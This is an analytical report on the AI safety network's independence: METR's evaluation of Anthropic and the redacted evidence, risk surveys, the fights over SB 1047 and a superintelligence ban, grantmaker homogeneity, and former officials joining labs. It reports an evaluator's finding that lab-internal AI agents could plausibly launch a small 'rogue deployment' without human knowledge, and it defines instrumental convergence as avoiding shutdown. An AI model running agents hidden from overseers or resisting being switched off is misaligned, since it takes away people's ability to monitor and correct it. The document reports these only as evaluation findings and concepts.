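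METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic was about a threshold the company had set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

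"Plausible" is a fair word for the evidence. The threshold is a doubling, and a doubling lies inside both of METR's ranges. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

which is just short of the line. That calculation uses October's figures, and METR's verdict was about models from July. Cotra, who had not described herself as part of the team, went further than the official review and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She has some of the closest known personal ties to the people behind Anthropic's safety policy, yet she took a harder line in public than her employer did.

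METR's estimate of speed is weak evidence of its independence, because the estimate may have helped Anthropic. The report appeared about two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, and investors may have been pleased to learn that its products were improving twice as fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that METR had "complete independence" and that many of its conclusions matched his own. The finding about the threshold is stronger evidence, because it contradicted Anthropic's published position and implied that the company's extra safeguards might be due sooner than it had said.

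### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the November assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

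McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what was causing the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons may be true, but because both favor secrecy, nobody outside can tell how much of it protects the public and how much protects Anthropic's lead.

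Infobae reported that METR admitted readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the redactions also stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR's social ties damage its credibility most when the evidence is hidden, because readers who must trust an evaluator's judgement have good reason to ask about the evaluator's friends. Those friendships would matter little if readers could see the data.

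A second evaluator could reduce the problem without making secrets public. Anthropic could show the unredacted evidence to a few statisticians or government scientists with no connection to the field, who would publish only whether they agreed with METR and how confident they were. Under the formula for independent opinions, one such review would add more information than several more from people in METR's own circle.

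The newer terms limit redactions to narrow categories, whereas the November terms covered everything non-public. The embedded team's first report will show whether the newer terms are better. But the design of Anthropic's models remains off limits, and design may explain much of the faster progress. Reuters quoted METR's promise that its report would openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

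### How METR treats other labs

METR's published work does not allow a direct comparison between Anthropic and its competitors. METR reviewed all or part of an Anthropic risk report five times between October 2025 and November 2026. The closest equivalent for OpenAI was a review of the methods OpenAI used to test its gpt-oss models for danger. METR also evaluated models from both companies before release, and it found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring. METR may have reviewed Anthropic more often because Anthropic asked for more reviews.

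The best comparison is the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These conclusions applied to the four companies together, so they don't show whether METR was gentler with any one of them.

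The four companies had no right to approve the publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 contained redactions, including details of a checklist of assurances from the company and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, said that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

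Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in November but also redacted an unusually large part of the important evidence. A lab that shows an evaluator little has little to redact, so ranking the labs by redactions alone would unfairly favor those that kept METR out.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more damaging to OpenAI than anything METR has published about Anthropic, but the attack itself explains the difference. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in the same period, on a smaller scale. An equally deep investigation of those breaches, under METR's current publication terms, would better test whether METR treats the two companies alike.

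## Whether the network thinks alike

People in the AI safety network mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They agree much less about what to do about it, and have argued in public over safety laws, a ban on superintelligence and Anthropic's promises. Critics who call the field an echo chamber tend to cite the shared fear of catastrophe, while defenders cite these public disagreements.

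### A shared fear, with a wide range

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". The same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He considers the risk from present models low.

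Palisade Research's interviews with current and former lab employees contain similar numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and had released 12 of 22 interviews, so the interviews are not a representative sample.

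A February 2026 survey covers more of the network's leaders. The organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, a 2021 poll of safety researchers, found medians of 20% and 30% on two differently worded questions.

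The summit's estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Someone at 14% thinks a good outcome is about six times as likely as a disaster, and could reasonably support very different policies from someone at 50%, who thinks the two are equally likely. But nobody gave less than 5%, so people who think the danger is negligible were missing.

Their absence could reflect selection rather than pressure to conform. A conference of earthquake engineers would also include few people who think earthquakes are harmless. One commenter complained more specifically that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, recommended essays by the group's central figures, and then presented the poll as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser agreed that the event drew heavily on one circle but said many attendees had probably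 answered the poll before reading the essays.

### How AI researchers outside the network compare

AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. About half gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

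The typical summit attendee would therefore be in the most worried quarter of these researchers. Other AI researchers share the network's fear, but its leaders hold a stronger version of it.

The survey is an imperfect control because Open Philanthropy paid for part of AI Impacts' work, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines would surpass people at every task.

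AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that differently worded questions about extinction produced similar answers, and that 95% of people who started the 2023 survey reached the end. This is a good answer to the suggestion that sceptics gave up halfway, but it says nothing about people who, like Dietterich, never started. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied. Suppose that 51% of the people who replied would give a 10% chance or more, but only 20% of the rest would. The figure for everyone invited would then be

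0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 23%

The 20% is invented, but it shows how far the result depends on who chose to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests how well people predict events, has also received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Its 2022 tournament included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Both groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were much lower than the summit's, although the questions differed.

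| Group | Date of answers | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |
| AI specialists (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% |

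If Open Philanthropy's funding reliably made its recipients more alarmed about AI, the last two rows would be hard to explain. The institute now runs a standing panel, and in spring 2026 it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Bloomberg considered the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to forecast AI's effects, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of its article.

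The panel and the network also differ on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. Summit attendees gave 2033. The two groups used different definitions of AGI, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. The network's leaders may therefore be closer to the truth than other experts on this question, rather than misled by each other.

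Surveys with no known link to the network's funders have mixed results. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them and found that existential risk was not their main concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, a sample too small to settle much. Almost 40% wanted frontier development to slow down, and about 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effects to be good, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

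Familiarity with the field's arguments may explain some of the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

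### Laws, bans and the pause pledge

The network's first large public split over legislation was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with Encode and another group. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

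Anthropic took a position between the two sides. It asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not formally endorse it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some whose employers opposed the bill, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it in September 2024.

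OpenAI and Meta are at the edge of the network or outside it, so their opposition is weak evidence of independent thinking within it. Anthropic's position is better evidence, because the company wanted weaker enforcement than nonprofits whose staff shared its fears, and it used its influence to get some of what it wanted.

Members of the network disagree more sharply about banning superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until there is strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Jaan Tallinn signed, but Altman and Amodei did not. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans within five days of each other. ControlAI, which Tallinn helps fund, wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to sayerji (2026), a hostile Substack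 writer who had first claimed that it drafted both.

The American proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% supported it in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something milder. Their letter says that society may need "the option to buy time", according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Amodei wants the labs to slow down together. Irving thinks this is too little, because a company that believed its own warnings could stop on its own.

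Tallinn helps to fund a campaign for laws that could halt the main business of Anthropic, a company he invested in. sayerji sees a hidden benefit to Anthropic. According to its summary, the American bill covers any system that someone could easily modify to gain the banned abilities. That would burden developers who let anyone download and alter their models most, and Anthropic keeps its models private. The provision might help Anthropic against those rivals, but a halt to advanced development would still stop Anthropic from building its next models.

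The third dispute is over Anthropic's 2023 pledge, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, a criticism aimed more at society than at Anthropic. Transformer ran a blunter headline, "The end of voluntary pauses".

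Reactions to Anthropic changing its pledge are harder to count than positions on SB 1047, because no bill forced organisations to choose a side. But the people most likely to feel betrayed were those who had defended Anthropic because of the pledge, which the company changed without their agreement.

### Criticism from outlets with the same funders

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has also criticised political groups on its funder's side of the debate. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* examines Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic gave $20 million. American law lets such groups keep their donors secret, unlike super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors.

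Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift for federal elections, so Transformer inferred that this money came from other donors, whose names remain secret. Transformer calls this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies, and notes that Leading the Future, its main opponent, names all the donors to its super PAC. Leading the Future also funds a separate group that keeps its donors secret.

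The criticism was potentially damaging because it gave the field's opponents a good argument during an election year. It doesn't seem to have achieved much. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, and its largest named individual donor, the AI researcher Michael Cohen, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Attacking an ally is also less risky than attacking a funder, though Transformer has done a little of that too, by printing Holly Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving.

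A reporter who disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which had invested in Anthropic, has also criticized the company. His article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, appeared in May 2025, when Anthropic released a model under its third level of safeguards. In 2023 the company had promised that before reaching the third level it would define the fourth, including tests to warn when a model was approaching it. Anthropic said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set thresholds for the fourth level. The reporter replied that the promised warning tests were still missing.

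### Grantmakers with similar careers

The people who award AI safety grants are more alike than these disputes suggest. In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding AI rules, published a census of these grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum. He used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to classify staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund.

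He found nobody working on AI safety who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Only six people had any experience at charities outside the movement, and none of them seemed to have awarded grants there. Such expertise was sometimes available nearby. One of Longview's nuclear specialists, for example, had spent a decade running grants at the Carnegie Corporation.

He also compared political experience with research experience. He counted one definite expert in political advocacy, gave half a point to each of five borderline cases and 0.15 to each of ten people with minor experience:

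1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

The same method gave 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every advocate. The ratio depends on his weights, and would fall to 2.2 if the five borderline cases counted fully as advocates and not as researchers. All five funders had turned his group down, which gave him a reason to find fault with them. He also could not classify the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. The finding about traditional foundations depends on how complete the online profiles were, but not on the weights.

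He argued that researchers prefer to fund research, which would explain why the field had about three policy researchers for every advocate. Causation could also run the other way, since a funder that values research will hire people who can judge it. Open Philanthropy had warned more generally in 2016 that its grants might come from "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

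The census's most worrying finding may concern procedure, which is a better predictor than friendship of the failures Janis described. Open Philanthropy published broad criteria but applied them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 without shared criteria for awarding points. One of its managers defended this, saying the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. That may protect it from uniform thinking, but a rejected applicant still cannot tell whether the decision reflected evidence or taste.

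Shared recruitment routes also limit the range of experience, and one summit attendee complained that most fellowships serve as internship programmes for the labs. Yet by February 2026 the summit's attendees had moved closer to the census author's view. Advocacy was among their top choices for the kinds of work that most needed more money, while technical safety research came tenth out of fourteen. The author's criticism may have helped to change their minds, or they may have responded to the same political events as he did.

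### What dissent has cost

People who left their labs have faced the best-documented financial risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested and two months before the company's stock market listing. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's warning and was still working at Anthropic when the Los Angeles Times quoted him a few days later. The warning concerned the whole industry, so supporting it may have been safer than attacking Anthropic's own conduct.

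Among nonprofits, the clearest example of lost funding is the Center for AI Policy, which had stopped operating by June 2025. Open Philanthropy told the group that it respected its policy thinking but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. Longview said it knew of more promising projects than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the group would blur its message about extinction to gain influence. These refusals came before the group's head publicly criticized the funders, so they were not punishment for it. Several grantmakers read his drafts and corrected mistakes, though one warned him that public complaints could make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted them to hire.

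Elmore's PauseAI US also failed to get money from Coefficient Giving, but she and the funder disagree about strategy as well as about Anthropic. Neither case shows a funder ending an existing grant because the recipient criticised it.

These cases are too few to show how the network usually treats its critics. Funders could learn more by comparing renewal rates for similar grants between organisations that have criticised them and organisations that have not. Grant databases show renewals but not rejected applications, so only the funders have the records to do this properly.

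## Whether the network has steered government towards the labs

People from the AI safety network have worked in Congress and the White House and have helped write American policy on AI. That gives them influence, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is capture only if the labs deliberately pushed policy away from the public interest. Which policies changed and who gained from them therefore matter more than who had access.

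### Horizon fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before, placed the fellows, and the first group cost nearly $3 million. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young led the majority leader's work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

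The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits such placements, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pays for fellows in Congress. Horizon's supporters and critics agreed that Washington had too few staff who understood technology. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on subjects their funder has an interest in, or draft laws its backers could gain from. Moskovitz personally owned Anthropic shares at the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company.

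Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 weakens his denial about screening. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

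The fellows' effect on legislation is hard to see. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions and senior aides supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Politicians have reason to play down outside influence, so these answers are weak evidence. But Politico did not identify any provision that a fellow wrote to help a lab, and Congress never enacted the licence Blumenthal proposed.

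### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's influence is easier to trace. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI whose fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. By the time Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was an Anthropic trustee.

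Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the case against RAND in a hostile 2024 letter to Matheny, in which he also accused RAND of helping the government censor social media. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped draft the order. Cruz also cited a later Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which would still amount to real influence.

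Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. This is weaker evidence than the drafts, because Alstott had worked in Biden's White House and probably knew what his former colleagues were planning. The ideas could have come from them rather than from him.

The order also did much less than RAND's experts wanted. In April 2023 Alstott had written a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In one email he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was not yet final. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress too. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement is some evidence against the claim that RAND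 was working for Anthropic.

OpenAI's Sam Altman did support licences, so RAND's proposal fitted his company's position better. Cruz cited Tasha McCauley as evidence of a personal tie between RAND and OpenAI. She was an adjunct researcher at RAND and had sat on OpenAI's board, where she voted to dismiss Altman.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more serious accusation about the Biden administration. In a 2024 interview quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said officials had told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" working closely with the government, which would protect them from competition. If officials did intend that, it would be strong evidence of a policy to favour the largest labs. But the claim depends on recollections of private meetings, and Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. Biden's executive order on AI did not limit the number of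 AI companies, and it directed agencies to promote competition. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Ben Buchanan and the chip controls

The Washington Examiner used a freedom of information request to find out how Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, first joined the White House. Matheny, who worked there from March 2021 to June 2022, hired him from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan joined under the same 1970 law as the Horizon fellows. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

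Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

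A second official, Tarun Chhabra, followed a similar path. He was a senior fellow at CSET and led the development of export control policy at the National Security Council, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He now runs national security policy at Anthropic. Two people from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, shaped a policy that Anthropic favours, and both later worked with Anthropic. This comes closer than any other episode in the dispute to the sequence that critics describe.

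The dates count against this charge. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET before the centre opened in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. The first broad export controls on chips took effect in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude. Anthropic was hardly in a position to direct American trade policy, and the officials had their own obvious reason for the controls, to slow China's military use of AI. Buchanan and Chhabra may well have learned at CSET to see chips as a strategic resource, but that would show the influence of a think tank and its donor rather than of a lab.

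### Officials who joined Anthropic

On 1 March 2026 David Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. Journalists and official biographies name two who took jobs there, Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) confirms Chhabra's post. Kelly had been a White House economic adviser and the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that she became Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments and that Buchanan advises the company.

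There may be a few more, since Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* mentions "several" such hires. But they are still a small minority. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* traced 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the prominent ones had gone to universities and think tanks. If Chhabra, Kelly and Buchanan are all among the 35, they are about 9% of the group.

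Sacks is closer to the truth about senior officials. Chhabra coordinated technology and national security at the White House, Buchanan was the president's AI adviser, and Kelly ran the body that tested the labs' models. An official who hopes for a job at a lab has some reason to treat it favourably. To show that this happened, a critic would have to find decisions that favoured Anthropic over its competitors. Kelly's institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, which is no sign of favouritism between them.

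Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members critics should count separately from employees. The members Anthropic lists include Christopher Fonzone, a senior lawyer in the Biden administration, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who oversaw nuclear weapons during Trump's first term. OpenAI also recruits from government. Its head of national security strategic initiatives, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

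Some people have moved from the labs into government. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that the AI Safety Institute was hurrying to appoint Paul Christiano, who had recently been an Anthropic trustee. His appointment put someone with an unusually close tie to one lab inside the body that tested all the labs.

If Anthropic hired former Biden officials to gain influence, it misjudged the politics. Varnham O'Regan reported that the hires annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, and that Anthropic then spent months looking for a head of government relations before choosing a Republican.

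### Money in the 2026 elections

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but ruled out using it for advertising in federal elections. Newspapers, unaware of this restriction, first assumed that the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift was legal, since government contractors may not make political contributions. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer thought the misunderstanding had probably helped the group, because politicians believed a rich company was behind it.

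Despite the restriction, money from people at Anthropic still reached the elections. Dario Amodei was among the funders of Public First's campaign, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Transformer found in official filings that two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, also gave directly to Public First's super PACs. The $5.5 million from undisclosed donors could have come from other employees or from people with no connection to the company.

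On the other side, Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future had more money, but Public First appears to have spent more.

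| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The spending and election figures come from NDTV Profit, which published them soon after the vote. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reported that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules.

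Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, SB 53, and won a seat in Congress, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The donation cannot have bought SB 53, because California had passed it the year before. Other legislators could still conclude from it that writing an AI safety law attracts political money. In the same way, Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, could discourage them from writing one.

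Legislators also had reasons unrelated to donations to favour AI rules. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

### Who gained from each measure

The main American measures put their costs on different companies:

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | RAND's advisers | Cruz, Andreessen | Developers above a computing threshold; revoked in 2025 |
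| California's SB 53, 2025 | Encode, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Developers above the same threshold, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Chip export controls, from 2022 | Security officials, later Anthropic | Nvidia | Companies that sell or ship advanced chips |
| Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, June 2026 | OpenAI supports federal testing in general | Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks opposed an earlier draft | Testing is voluntary |
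| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed it | No frontier lab that signed | Signatories only, and nobody can enforce it |

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico in 2023 that rules for frontier models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote Biden's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, replied that limits on who may do risky work would favour today's leading companies. Venkatasubramanian is right about licences, and Levine is right about reporting rules with a high threshold.

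Biden's order and SB 53 both use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and cost about $139 million. Few start-ups can spend that on one model. But the threshold is fixed and computing gets cheaper, so more companies will reach it. If the price halved every two years, the cost would fall to about $17 million in six years. SB 53's revenue test would still spare smaller companies most of its duties.

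SB 53 gave Anthropic a modest advantage over other large labs. The company already published a safety framework and test results, so the law mainly made its competitors do the same. Anthropic publicly endorsed the law, so critics can show that it acted deliberately. They still have to show that the public would be better off if large labs could keep their safety plans and serious accidents secret.

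Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy, which SB 53 drew on. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* noted that the study had helped to inform legislation. Cuéllar became an Anthropic trustee less than four months after the governor signed the law. Nobody has shown that he and Anthropic discussed a role while he was writing the report, but Anthropic could easily publish the date of their first contact.

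The chip controls help every American lab by making it harder for Chinese rivals to buy computing power. They directly hurt chip makers, above all Nvidia, which was much bigger than Anthropic when the controls began. They do little harm to American AI start-ups, except those that sell chips or computing power abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew Biden's last chip rule, which would have limited sales to most countries, but earlier limits on China remained.

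In May 2026 Trump was considering an order that would have regulated frontier models. According to Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, played key roles in persuading him not to sign it. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, says Elon Musk also lobbied Trump, who then brought back a "gutted" version. The order he signed on 2 June provides for voluntary testing. Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that develop frontier models, so this was lobbying by labs, but by ones that people in the safety network do not consider allies.

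The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord places no obligations on start-ups. The labs gain some public credit for promises that no court will enforce, which would be a problem if Congress treated the accord as a reason not to pass a law.

### The federal government's measures against Anthropic

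The federal government has treated Anthropic worse than it has treated any other American lab. Talks on military use of Claude broke down in early 2026 because Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the secretary of war used two laws to exclude the company's products from his department's contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

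Anthropic has won one of its two lawsuits and lost the other, because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had misused one of the laws, which is about an "adversary" who might compromise a security system. She called the decision unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her permanent injunction still blocks that designation.

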